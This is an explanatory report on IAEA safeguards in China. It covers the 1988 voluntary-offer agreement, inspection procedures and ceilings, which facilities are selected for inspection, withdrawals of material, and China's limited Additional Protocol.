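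The IAEA's Board of Governors has two powers if inspections run into problems. Under Article 17, it can call on China to take an action without delay if it decides the action is essential and urgent for verification, even if the two sides are still in a dispute over the matter. Under Article 18, if the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that material has stayed in the selected facilities, apart from permitted withdrawals, it can call on China to fix this immediately. If China does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board can report it.

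Under the IAEA's statute, such a report goes to all member states and to the Security Council and General Assembly of the United Nations. The IAEA can also cut off assistance to a state or suspend its rights as a member. China could veto any binding measure in the Security Council, but it could not stop the Board from reporting.

The Board would have to give China more time than it must give a non-nuclear-weapon state. The standard comprehensive agreement lets the Board report as soon as it finds that it cannot verify that no material has been diverted, whereas Article 18 of China's agreement requires it first to call on China to remedy the problem and allow a reasonable time to comply. Under both agreements, the Board must consider how much assurance inspections have already provided and give the state a chance to offer more. A withdrawal that China has properly notified cannot be grounds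 for a finding, whatever China does with the material.

The parties can take ordinary disagreements to a joint liaison group or to the Board, where China has a right to take part in the discussion. They can also use binding arbitration, in which each side chooses one arbitrator and those two choose a third. Both sides must agree to arbitration, whereas under the comprehensive model either side can demand it. A finding by the Board under Article 18 cannot go to arbitration.

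### From selection to inspection

The procedures are easier to follow with an example. Suppose that on 10 March the IAEA selects an enrichment plant on China's list.

China must then send an initial report by 30 April, listing all the nuclear material in the plant as of 31 March. Meanwhile the two sides negotiate the "subsidiary arrangements", a detailed document on how the general rules will work at this plant. They must make every effort to bring it into effect within 90 days, in this case by 8 June, and can extend the period only by agreement. The IAEA can start applying safeguards to the material in the initial report before the arrangements are ready, so a delay does not keep inspectors out.

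**Design information.** China must describe the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the form and flow of nuclear material through it, and the operator's methods of measuring and recording that material. Under Article 8 the IAEA may ask only for the minimum it needs. China can keep drawings it considers especially sensitive and let the IAEA study them in China, as long as the IAEA can easily go back to them later. (The designs of AI data centers might call for a similar rule.) Inspectors may also visit the plant to verify the description.

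The IAEA uses this information to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones for which it can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. It also chooses the plant's strategic points. China can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. At an enrichment plant, this area might be the centrifuge hall. Inspectors could then account for the uranium entering and leaving the hall without needing to know how the centrifuges work.

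**Reports.** If uranium leaves one of these areas on 12 July, China must report the change by 30 August, within 30 days of the end of the month. If the operator takes a physical inventory on 1 October, China must send the report on it by 31 October. That report compares the books with the new count and states how much material is unaccounted for. China must also send a special report without delay if it believes an unusual event has caused a large loss of material, or if a barrier has changed so that someone could remove material without permission.

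The reports are in Chinese, although the standard text for comprehensive safeguards agreements requires English, French, Russian or Spanish unless the parties agree otherwise. The operator keeps the records on which the reports are based for at least five years, and inspectors can examine them.

China can reject inspectors the IAEA proposes. Under Articles 9 and 83, the IAEA gives China each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and China has 30 days to say whether it accepts the person. China can also object to an inspector it has already approved, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If China refused so many people that inspections suffered, the IAEA's director general would refer the matter to the Board. Non-nuclear-weapon states have the same right of refusal.

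The agreement provides for three types of inspection:

- **Ad hoc inspections** confirm the initial report and any changes since then, and check material that China is importing or exporting. Until the parties have settled the strategic points, inspectors checking the initial report can go anywhere that it shows nuclear material to be.
- **Routine inspections** check the later reports against the plant's records and the material itself. Inspectors can go only to the strategic points and see only the required records.
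- **Special inspections** are for cases in which China has sent a special report, or in which the IAEA considers that it lacks the information to do its job. The two sides must consult at once, and inspectors can visit additional places only with China's agreement.

If China refused access for a special inspection, the Board could demand urgent action. But the IAEA can use special inspections only to meet its responsibilities under this agreement, which concern material in selected facilities, so they would not give inspectors grounds to search for a secret enrichment plant.

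For a routine inspection of this plant, the IAEA must give at least a week's notice. The minimum is 24 hours for non-reactor plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. The notice includes the inspectors' names, the facility and the dates. Under Article 82, the IAEA may also carry out some routine inspections without notice, choosing them at random. It must take China's operating plans into account when it does so, and whenever practicable it tells China in advance the general periods when it expects to visit. The operator may therefore know roughly when to expect inspectors, though not the day.

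At the plant, inspectors can read the records, make their own measurements, check that instruments are accurate, and obtain duplicates of the operator's samples. They can attach seals and install their own equipment if the subsidiary arrangements provide for it. They may not operate the plant's equipment or direct the staff, so they have to ask if they need a valve opened. Chinese officials can accompany them as long as this does not delay or hinder the work. If China decides that unusual circumstances require tighter limits on access, the two sides must quickly arrange another way for the IAEA to do its job, and the director general reports the arrangement to the Board.

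The IAEA reports its inspection results to China, including the amount of material unaccounted for in each material balance area and the accuracy of that figure. Under Article 5, it may not give information from the inspections to other states or the public. The Board and the staff who need the information can see it, and the IAEA can publish a summary of the material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and China agrees. According to the website Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it makes in nuclear-weapon states. So although outsiders can read the rules for inspecting a Chinese plant, they cannot find out how thoroughly the IAEA has inspected it.

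### Limits on the amount of inspection

The agreement limits routine inspection according to how many effective kilograms of nuclear material a plant handles. For plutonium, this figure is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so doubling the enrichment quadruples the figure. For less enriched uranium, the weight is multiplied by a very small fixed number.

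| Material | Multiply weight in kg by | Weight that makes one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 0.2² = 0.04 | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 0.0001 | 10,000 kg |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or less) | 0.00005 | 20,000 kg |

Articles 77 and 78 use these quantities to set ceilings on inspection, measured in inspector-days. An inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the plant for up to eight hours, and an inspector-year is 300 inspector-days. In the formulas, E is the larger of the plant's stock of nuclear material and the amount that leaves the plant in a year at normal capacity, both in effective kilograms.

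| Type of facility | Most routine inspection allowed in a year |
|---|---|
| Any facility with E of 5 or less | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | One sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 inspector-days |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is more |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days |

A power reactor of any size gets at most 50 inspector-days a year, so two inspectors could spend 25 days there. Most reactors use fuel in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, which leaves them less to measure than at a plant handling gas or powder.

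The enrichment plant takes more arithmetic. As an illustration, suppose it makes 60 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 4 percent. It starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and its leftover depleted uranium, known as tails, contains 0.25 percent. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, which gives the amount of natural uranium the plant needs:

feed = 60 × (4 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) = about 488 tonnes

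The tails are what remains after the plant has taken out its product:

tails = 488 − 60 = 428 tonnes

Converted to effective kilograms, the two outputs are:

product: 60,000 kg × 0.0016 = 96

tails: 428,000 kg × 0.00005 = about 21.4

The total is about 117 effective kilograms, assuming that both product and tails leave the plant each year and that the stock on site is smaller than this. The ceiling is then:

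100 + 0.4 × 117 = about 147 inspector-days

Three inspectors could work at the plant for 49 days each. The tails weigh seven times as much as the product but contribute less than a fifth of the total, because they would be little use to a bomb maker without much more enrichment.

If the same plant made its 60 tonnes at 6 percent, it would come under the stricter formula for enrichment above 5 percent. Product and tails would total about 250 effective kilograms, and the ceiling would be 30 × √250, or about 475 inspector-days, more than triple the ceiling at the lower enrichment. The IAEA would also need to give only 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection.

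Because the formula uses a square root, the ceiling rises more slowly than the amount of material. A plant that separates a tonne of plutonium a year has a ceiling of about 950 inspector-days, ignoring the uranium it recovers. If it separated four tonnes, the ceiling would only double, allowing half as much inspection per kilogram. The ceiling for a plant of this type cannot be set below 450 inspector-days, so plants with less than 225 effective kilograms have a higher ceiling than the formula alone would give.

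These figures are upper limits on routine inspection only, and the IAEA can carry out special inspections in addition. Article 76 requires the IAEA to inspect no more than it needs to. To decide how much inspection is needed, the IAEA considers whether the material is loose or in countable items, how reliable China's own accounting is, and how independent that accounting is of the plant's operator. China can ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on certain plants.

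A fuel plant of the same size in Japan would have the same inspection ceiling, because the 1988 agreement uses the formulas of the model comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspection of a selected Chinese plant can therefore be about as demanding as inspection in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

### What inspectors can establish

However, the conclusions the IAEA can draw from inspections in China are much narrower than under a comprehensive agreement. Safeguards under a comprehensive agreement are meant to detect and deter diversion. Under Article 28 of China's agreement, they are meant only to detect, in good time, the withdrawal of significant quantities of material from selected facilities, except for withdrawals that follow the agreement's rules. Trying to deter China from taking material for weapons would have little point, because the agreement lets it do so after giving notice.

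Suppose the enrichment plant sends a tonne of uranium in January to a power station that the IAEA has also selected. In June, China gives notice that it is withdrawing another tonne, and sends it to a military plant. After each shipment, the inspectors find that the accounts match the remaining stock, so China passes both inspections. The inspectors have no right to follow the second tonne or to ask what it is for. If China also has an enrichment plant that it never listed, these inspections would not reveal it.

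The IAEA words its annual finding to allow for permitted withdrawals. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the exception as "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". Because of this exception, the finding would remain true even if a state had withdrawn everything.

China also has little reason to cheat at a selected facility, because it can easily give notice of a withdrawal. Inspections are more likely to find careless accounting, or a theft that the operator has missed or concealed from the government. Von Baeckmann considered this a side benefit of safeguards in nuclear-weapon states, since they give some confidence that national authorities are protecting the material from terrorists. The exception is material that China owes to a foreign supplier. China could have a motive to hide a withdrawal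 of this material, because it would have to replace whatever it took, and the inspections check whether it is keeping that promise.

Von Baeckmann hoped that safeguards in these states would become more important if they agreed to reduce their nuclear weapons, but the IAEA would then need to cover all their civilian material. China could offer all its civilian plants under the existing agreement by adding them to the list. It would also have to give up its right to withdraw the material, either by amending the agreement or by making a separate commitment.

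## Which facilities China offers and which are inspected

By April 2026 China had offered 30 nuclear facilities to the IAEA, up from nine in 2004. The IAEA applied safeguards at only three of the offered facilities in 2019 and two in 2023.

### The offer and the selection

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the figure of 30 in its April 2026 report on how China carries out the NPT. It named these types of facility:

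- reactors of several kinds: pressurized water (the most common type for generating electricity), research, and one each of the heavy water and high-temperature gas-cooled types
- one plant for enriching uranium
- one production line for fuel elements

The ministry did not name the sites or give the number of each type. Submitting a facility only puts it on the list from which the IAEA may choose, so the ministry's statement that China had "submitted 30 nuclear facilities for IAEA safeguards" does not mean that inspectors visit all 30.

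The list of offered facilities, which the IAEA calls "eligible", had 26 entries in 2019, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a restricted document that the blog Arms Control Law posted. Much of the growth since 2004 probably comes from new power reactors. Some of the additions may be imports whose suppliers asked for safeguards, as Wang and Xu describe. Supplier requests cannot be the whole explanation, though, because China designed the gas-cooled reactor itself and still offered it.

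The selected facilities are easier to identify, since the IAEA names them in an annex to its annual report. The annex to the IAEA's *Annual Report for 2019* (2020) lists three in China:

- **HTR-PM**, a high-temperature gas-cooled power reactor at Rongcheng in Shandong province
- **HTR-10**, a small research reactor of the same family at Nankou in Beijing
- **an enrichment plant** at Hanzhong in Shaanxi province, which the annex calls simply "Shaanxi"

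The IAEA had the same three types of facility under safeguards in 2018. Its annex for 2023 lists only HTR-PM and the enrichment plant. HTR-10 left safeguards between those years, either because the IAEA dropped it or because China took it off the list. The first seems more likely, since the IAEA by then had HTR-PM, the full-size version, to inspect, but neither side gives a reason in these documents.

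In both 2019 and 2023, the IAEA applied no safeguards at any of China's pressurized water reactors, which produce most of its nuclear electricity. It also applied none at the heavy water reactor or the fuel production line, although China had offered facilities of these types by 2026.

### Why the IAEA selects so few

The IAEA still chooses among offered facilities much as von Baeckmann described in 1988. It first considers whether another agreement requires the state to accept safeguards, and then whether inspectors would gain useful experience with new methods or equipment. It also considers whether safeguards at the facility would save money elsewhere. For example, if inspectors measure and seal a cylinder of enriched uranium before it leaves the exporting country, they may have less to do when it arrives in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

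These considerations have little to do with whether the nuclear-weapon state might use the material in weapons. The IAEA treats its inspections there mainly as a way to meet commitments and improve its work in other countries.

An ordinary Chinese power reactor does poorly by these standards, unless a supplier has asked for safeguards on it. Inspectors already have plenty of practice with power reactors, since the IAEA had 248 of them under safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements in 2023. Inspecting a reactor that uses its fuel in China also would not reduce the work of inspecting exports.

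Money also affects which facilities the IAEA inspects. Its regular safeguards budget was about €143 million in 2023, and it spent nearly all of it. Member states gave roughly €16 million more in voluntary contributions. This had to cover 724 facilities and hundreds of smaller locations, such as laboratories that hold a little nuclear material. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. It must apply safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states but generally has only the right to do so in China, so China is an obvious place to economize.

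Inspections in other countries give a rough idea of how much work fuller coverage in China would take. In 2019 the IAEA spent 375 person-days inspecting 17 power reactor facilities in India and Pakistan, or about 22 at each. If 25 of the facilities China has offered are power reactors that the IAEA has not selected, inspecting them at the same rate would take about 550 person-days a year. The IAEA spent 392 person-days on inspections in all five nuclear-weapon states combined in 2019.

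An organization of the IAEA's size could afford this, but it would be hard to do it only in China. In 2019, the five states had offered 400 facilities in total, and the IAEA had selected 11. Selecting the rest would have increased the number of facilities under safeguards by about half. The IAEA could then report that fuel had stayed in civilian reactors, but these countries have other uranium and plutonium for their weapons.

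Fairness is still a reason to select more of the offered facilities. Many non-nuclear-weapon states continue to resent the unequal treatment that led to the voluntary offers. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* describes how countries of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, repeated their demand in 2019 that the nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. A Brazilian fuel manufacturer, for example, benefits little from a Chinese competitor being eligible for inspection if inspectors never visit.

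### China compared with the other four

The IAEA does not publish inspection counts for each nuclear-weapon state, but the restricted report for 2019 includes them for that one year. The last column of the table comes from the public annex for 2023.

| State | Offered, 2019 | Selected, 2019 | Inspections, 2019 | Person-days of inspection, 2019 | Facilities under safeguards, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
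| China | 26 | 3 | 8 | 67 | Shaanxi enrichment plant; HTR-PM power reactor |
| France | 17 | 3 | 23 | 110 | La Hague reprocessing plant; Melox fuel plant; Georges Besse II enrichment plant |
| Russia | 23 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Store at Angarsk |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 43 | 200 | Capenhurst enrichment plant; two stores at Sellafield |
| United States | 273 | 1 | 4 | 11 | Store at Savannah River |
| Total | 400 | 11 | 79 | 392 | 10 facilities |

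These figures don't show China to be especially closed. The IAEA had selected a larger share of the facilities on China's list than of those on the British, Russian or American lists, and it spent more than four times as many person-days inspecting in China as in Russia and the United States combined. The United States had offered ten times as many facilities as China, but inspectors visited one of them, four times. The number of facilities a state offers is therefore a poor guide to how much inspection it receives.

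The total has also fallen far below the roughly 900 person-days in 1986, before China had an agreement. The number of selected facilities has stayed roughly constant since 2015.

The kind of material involved sets China apart. The selected facilities in France and Britain include places that separate, process or store plutonium. At the end of 2023, the IAEA had about 12,100 significant quantities of separated plutonium under safeguards worldwide, 90 percent of it in the nuclear-weapon states. (A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive.) Little or none of this plutonium can have been in China, because enrichment plants and uranium-fueled reactors don't handle separated plutonium.

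The 2019 report also gives totals for the five states by type of facility, and these show how the eight inspections in China were divided. China had the only power reactor and the only research reactor among the selected facilities, so the totals for those two types must be the figures for HTR-PM and HTR-10. Subtracting them from China's totals gives the figures for the enrichment plant.

| Facility in China | Inspections, 2019 | Person-days of inspection | Visits to verify the design |
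|---|---|---|---|
| Shaanxi enrichment plant | 7 | 65 | 1 |
| HTR-10 research reactor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| HTR-PM power reactor | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 67 | 4 |

Nearly all the inspection in China that year therefore took place at one plant. The same subtraction gives 21 inspections and 97 person-days for the French enrichment plant, and 22 inspections and 126 person-days for the British one. Inspectors went to Shaanxi a third as often but did more work per visit, about nine person-days compared with five or six.

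Distance may be part of the reason. The IAEA also counts the calendar days that its staff spend in the field, including travel and rest, and in China these came to 172, or 2.6 for each person-day of inspection. In Britain the ratio was 1.6. (The two visits to verify the design of HTR-PM raise the Chinese figure somewhat, because they used up staff time without counting as inspections.)

The Shaanxi plant also received less inspection than the 1988 agreement permits. The IAEA used 65 inspector-days there, while the ceiling is always above 100 for an enrichment plant that stays at or below 5 percent enrichment and handles more than five effective kilograms.

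### The enrichment plant in Shaanxi

The enrichment complex at Hanzhong, also called Plant 405, predates its safeguards. China decided to build it in October 1969 as part of the "Third Line", a program that placed strategic industries deep inland. By the mid-1980s the complex was running a pilot centrifuge facility. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, reportedly supplied China with European centrifuge technology.

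The plant that the IAEA selected uses Russian centrifuges. Its first two stages started up in March 1998 and April 2000, according to the WISE Uranium Project, a website that follows the uranium industry. The environmental group Bellona (2007) reported that the Russian state company Tenex had signed a deal to help China build a fourth centrifuge facility, which would make low-enriched uranium for civilian power stations. Russia delivered the centrifuges for this fourth stage to Hanzhong.

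Centrifuges are among the most sensitive goods in the nuclear trade because a plant that uses them to make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator rearranges them or runs the uranium through again. A centrifuge sale is the kind for which, according to Wang and Xu, a supplier may ask China to put a facility on its list. The IAEA's first consideration, a legal obligation under another agreement, would then apply.

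Russia, China and the IAEA worked together on how to safeguard the plant in the Tripartite Enrichment Project. Russia had an interest in keeping its centrifuge design secret, China in running the plant without interruptions, and the IAEA in getting enough access to support its findings.

To see why they needed a joint approach, it helps to consider what an operator could do wrong at an enrichment plant. Uranium arrives in steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when heated. It passes through long chains of centrifuges, called cascades, and leaves in other cylinders as enriched product or depleted tails. An operator who wanted to cheat could:

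- remove some of the uranium that is in the accounts
- bring in extra uranium that is not in the accounts, enrich it and take it away
- enrich uranium to a higher level than the plant has declared

Inspectors can catch the first method with ordinary accountancy, by weighing cylinders and sampling their contents, without needing to see a centrifuge. The other two methods are harder to detect from outside the cascade hall, because the cylinders could all be in order. Inspectors would want to look at the pipework in the hall, take swabs or measure the enrichment of the gas, all of which would bring them close to the technology that the supplier wants to hide.

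The second and third methods are not much of a threat in China, because a government that may lawfully make highly enriched uranium elsewhere has no need to make it secretly at an inspected plant. But they are the main worry at an enrichment plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The work at Hanzhong let the IAEA learn about Russian centrifuges in a country where a mistake would do little harm, and that experience would be useful if Russia ever sold such a plant to a country without nuclear weapons.

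It is less clear how much of the Hanzhong complex is under safeguards. The IAEA's annexes list it as a single entry, "Shaanxi", without naming its stages, and the 2019 report counts "facilities or parts thereof". The complex has also grown, with Chinese centrifuges as well as Russian ones. In March 2018 the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation announced that it had put a new generation of centrifuges, which it had designed itself, into production there.

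The plant's share of China's enrichment is probably shrinking as well. Zhang (2023), in *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023*, identifies Hanzhong, Lanzhou and Emeishan as China's three large centrifuge sites producing low-enriched uranium for civilian use. China completed two large new plants in 2023 and began building two more in late 2024, one of them on a new site belonging to Plant 405. Zhang expected the latter two to start operating as early as late 2026. But China's 2026 report still refers to "a uranium enrichment plant", in the singular.

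### The gas-cooled reactor

HTR-PM is a new type of power reactor that Tsinghua University in Beijing developed from HTR-10, which produces 10 megawatts of heat and has run since 2000. HTR-PM has two reactor modules that drive a single turbine and produce 200 megawatts of electricity. China added HTR-PM to the list of facilities it offers for inspection, and the IAEA selected it in September 2017.

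Wang, Doo and colleagues, from Tsinghua and the IAEA, describe the safeguards work in *Implementation of Safeguards Measures at the High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Pebble-Bed Module*. The IAEA had never applied safeguards to this reactor model, so the two organizations agreed to develop and test the measures together.

The difficulty is the fuel. An ordinary power reactor contains a hundred or more fuel assemblies, each several meters long and with its own serial number. Inspectors can count them when the operator opens the reactor to refuel it, then seal the reactor when the operator closes it. If the seal is intact a year later, the fuel is still inside.

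HTR-PM burns uranium in balls, or "pebbles", about 6 centimeters across, and each module holds hundreds of thousands of them. The operator refuels without shutting down, adding fresh pebbles at the top while others come out at the bottom. A pebble may pass through the core several times before it is used up. Inspectors therefore never get a chance to count the fuel in the core, and they cannot seal the reactor shut for a year.

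*High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactor with Pebble Fuel*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, describes this fuel as similar in some respects to an ordinary reactor's fuel assemblies, which are separate items, and in others to the loose material at an enrichment plant. Pebbles can be counted, but there are too many for inspectors to follow one by one. Each contains only a few grams of uranium, so stealing a useful amount would take thousands of pebbles. That makes theft harder, but it also means that the loss of a few would be easy to miss.

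A Tsinghua paper, *Safeguard challenges and consideration on nuclear safeguards for HTR-PM*, proposes keeping the methods that work at conventional plants, such as isolating the nuclear material, and changing the accounting. Inspectors could seal the containers of fresh and used pebbles, watch the routes between them with cameras, and use counters to track pebbles entering and leaving the core. They would then be checking flows of material, much as they do at an enrichment plant.

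The IAEA also selected the reactor late, when Tsinghua had completed the design and the builders had nearly finished. Any camera mount or measuring point the designers had not planned for would have to fit into a finished building. Wang and colleagues therefore listed features that China could change in the export version to make later units easier to inspect, an approach specialists call "safeguards by design".

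The mention of exports helps explain why China volunteered. Any non-nuclear-weapon state that buys one of these reactors will have to put it under comprehensive safeguards. Buying a reactor that the IAEA did not know how to inspect would be risky, and China could reduce that risk by letting the IAEA practice on the first one. The IAEA also benefited, because it could prepare before one went to a country where it had to draw firm conclusions.

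China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents the project as a significant contribution to the IAEA's abilities, and lists several other contributions. In 2007, China joined the program through which member states help the IAEA develop its methods. It has worked on the uncertainty of nuclear measurements, analyzes samples as part of the IAEA's network of laboratories, and runs a training center with the IAEA. The ministry naturally describes all this favorably, but the papers on HTR-PM support its account of the reactor.

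The reactor received little inspection at first. In 2019 inspectors visited twice to verify its design and did not inspect any nuclear material, as one would expect before a reactor starts up.

### The annual conclusion and the withdrawals of 2019

The IAEA draws a single conclusion each year for all five nuclear-weapon states, with its usual exception for permitted withdrawals. The conclusions for 2019, 2023 (as reported by Nuclear Engineering International) and 2024 all took this form. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether any state withdrew material.

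The background section of the 2019 report adds that there were "no such withdrawals" from the selected facilities in France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is the only nuclear-weapon state missing from that list. The omission probably means that China withdrew material from safeguards in 2019 and that the IAEA considered the withdrawal to be within the rules.

The most likely source is the Shaanxi plant. That year, the IAEA inspected nuclear material only there and at HTR-10, which is very small. An enrichment plant has to ship its product somewhere. The IAEA had not selected any Chinese fuel factory, so uranium sent to one left safeguards even if it was bound for a civilian power station. China's accounting reports also show that material was moving. They contained 1,205 "reporting units" on changes in stock during 2019, whereas Russia, whose only selected facility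 was a storage facility, reported none.

One objection to this explanation is that France and Britain also had enrichment plants under safeguards that ship their product, yet the IAEA recorded no withdrawals there. Differences between the agreements may explain this. Britain's offer covers all its civilian industry, so uranium sent from Capenhurst to another British civilian plant stays within the offer, even if inspectors do not follow it. France likewise designates material as well as facilities. China's offer is a list of facilities, so a shipment to a plant the IAEA has not selected may count as a withdrawal even when the uranium's use has not changed. The IAEA has not confirmed that this is the reason.

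HTR-10 is another possibility. If China removed it from the list late in 2019, the IAEA would still have counted it as under safeguards that year, and its fuel would have counted as a withdrawal. The reactor was gone from the annex by 2023, but China could also have removed it in 2020, 2021 or 2022.

The 2019 report does not give the amount or type of material that China withdrew, or the number of withdrawals. The IAEA should know from China's notices how much material left safeguards, but it may not know where the material went.

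## What China's Additional Protocol requires

China's Additional Protocol requires China to report on its nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. It is meant to help the IAEA find undeclared nuclear work in other countries, and it gives inspectors no new right to visit any place in China. It would therefore rarely help the IAEA trace material that China has withdrawn from safeguards.

Spain's delegate explained the reasoning in July 1996, while a committee of IAEA member states was negotiating the model Protocol. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a history of the talks, summarizes the argument. The search for hidden nuclear material concerns states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, because only they have promised to declare all their material. But finding it takes help from other countries. If a government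 buys parts abroad for a secret reactor, for example, the seller's government may know about the sale. Spain concluded that every country had a duty to carry out whatever measures applied to it.

The nuclear-weapon states were reluctant at first. In October 1996 they joined India in arguing that the title of the model text should refer only to comprehensive agreements. Belgium then proposed that each nuclear-weapon state identify the measures it could apply. The United States, Britain and France supported this at least in part. China opposed it, as did Brazil, which disliked letting states choose among the measures. By January 1997 most of the five had decided to accept some measures, and Britain presented wording they had worked out together. The final text gives each of them a choice similar to the one Belgium proposed. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Board of Governors could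 not have agreed on the model Protocol without the commitments the five made at its meeting that May.

### What China declares

In *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (2009), Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, went through the five texts article by article. They report that China dropped some of the declarations in the Model Additional Protocol and limited the others to activities carried out for, or in cooperation with, a non-nuclear-weapon state.

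| Article | What a state declares under the model | China's version, as Uribe and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a.i | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the government funds or authorizes | Left out |
| 2.a.ii | Operating information that would make safeguards at a plant more effective or efficient | Left out |
| 2.a.iii | The use and contents of each building on a nuclear site | Left out |
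| 2.a.iv | The scale of certain activities, mostly the manufacture of specialized equipment | Limited |
| 2.a.v | Uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore | Limited |
| 2.a.vi | Large amounts of uranium or thorium not yet pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment | Limited |
| 2.a.vii | Nuclear material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards | Limited |
| 2.a.viii | Certain waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 | Limited |
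| 2.a.ix | Exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material, and confirmation of imports on request | Exports limited, imports apparently left out |
| 2.a.x | Ten-year plans for developing the fuel cycle | Limited |
| 2.b | Fuel-cycle research that the government does not fund, authorize or control | Limited, and only if the IAEA asks |

If a Chinese factory makes rotor tubes for the centrifuges at Hanzhong, China does not have to declare this work. If the factory also makes tubes for a plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state, China must declare the factory's location and the scale of its work for that customer. The same distinction applies to mines. Russia's Protocol, the Russian Federation and IAEA's *Дополнительный протокол*, has a similar limit. For mines, it requires only the location of those that produce for a non-nuclear-weapon state and their yearly output for that state.

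Two points in the table are uncertain. Uribe and colleagues write that China omitted Article 2.a.ix, but they describe only the part about confirming imports, and their own table does not list the article as missing. So China probably reports its equipment exports but has not agreed to confirm imports. That would leave a small gap, because a country could claim to have sold centrifuge parts to China when it had kept them for a secret plant. Russia agreed to confirm such imports within 60 days of a request.

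It is also unclear which research China must report. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says China reports fuel-cycle activities it carries out with non-nuclear-weapon states. If China dropped all government-funded research from its protocol, as the Los Alamos comparison indicates, its reports would miss much of this cooperation, because state companies and institutes do most of China's nuclear work. The two accounts would agree if China had reworded Article 2.b to cover government research as well.

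China seems to have kept the model's deadlines, which also appear in the Russian text. Its first declaration was due on 24 September 2002, 180 days after the Protocol entered into force. China must send an update by 15 May each year, even if nothing has changed, and report equipment exports every quarter.

For exports of equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states, the Protocol turned China's 1993 promise into a legal duty with deadlines. It also covers subjects that the promise did not, such as manufacturing and mining for foreign customers. But the promise applies to trade with any country, including trade with Russia, which the Protocol does not cover.

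### Following one export

Suppose a Chinese company ships eight reactor coolant pumps to a non-nuclear-weapon state on 10 February. The pumps contain no nuclear material, so they would not appear in the accounts that inspectors check under a safeguards agreement.

The first quarter ends on 31 March, and China must report the shipment within 60 days, by 30 May. Its report identifies the pumps and gives their number, their export date and where the buyer intends to use them. The IAEA can compare this with what the buyer's government has declared. Suppose the government has declared one reactor under construction, and the reactor's drawings show four coolant pumps.

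The extra four may be spares or may be for a second reactor. If the buyer's country has a Protocol based on the full model text, the IAEA can ask that country to confirm the import. If the IAEA asked on 10 June, the country would have to answer by 9 August.

- If the government confirms that eight pumps arrived and says that four are in a warehouse, inspectors can ask to see them.
- If it says that only four arrived, then China's report is wrong, somebody diverted the rest on the way, or the government is hiding them. The IAEA would press the buyer for an explanation and could use complementary access there to look for the missing pumps.

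The IAEA could also ask China to clarify its report. The Russian Protocol requires Russia to answer such questions when they concern safeguards in a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the Chinese one probably does too, since the Model Additional Protocol has a similar clause. But inspectors could not visit the Chinese factory to check its production and shipping records or count the pumps still in stock.

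Uribe and colleagues think China's reports are of limited use because they often repeat what the other country has already told the IAEA. That is a fair criticism of reports on nuclear material, which a state with a comprehensive agreement must itself declare, but it is less fair of reports on equipment. Under the model text, a country reports the equipment it exports but has to confirm an import only when the IAEA asks, and without China's report the IAEA might not know to ask. A second report on the same shipment is still useful because it may contradict the first.

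The comparison works less well if the buyer's country has no Protocol in force, because the IAEA then has no right under a Protocol to demand confirmation or visit the warehouse. In April 2019, some countries important to China's nuclear trade still had no Protocol in force, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Algeria, where China had built a reactor without the IAEA's knowledge, had signed a Protocol but not brought it into force. Pakistan had not begun to negotiate one. Pakistan has nuclear weapons but is a non-nuclear-weapon state by the NPT's definition, so China's reports should include exports to it. In such cases, China's report might be the only official information the IAEA received about the equipment.

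### How the Chinese government learns of the export

The Protocol binds the Chinese government, and the IAEA deals with the government rather than with companies. China therefore needs domestic rules that make companies supply the information the Protocol requires.

China already had export licensing rules from the 1990s, so the licensing office would know about the eight pumps from the application to ship them. Export licenses are less helpful for the Protocol's other subjects. A factory's total work for foreign customers may not appear in its license applications, and a joint research project may involve no exports.

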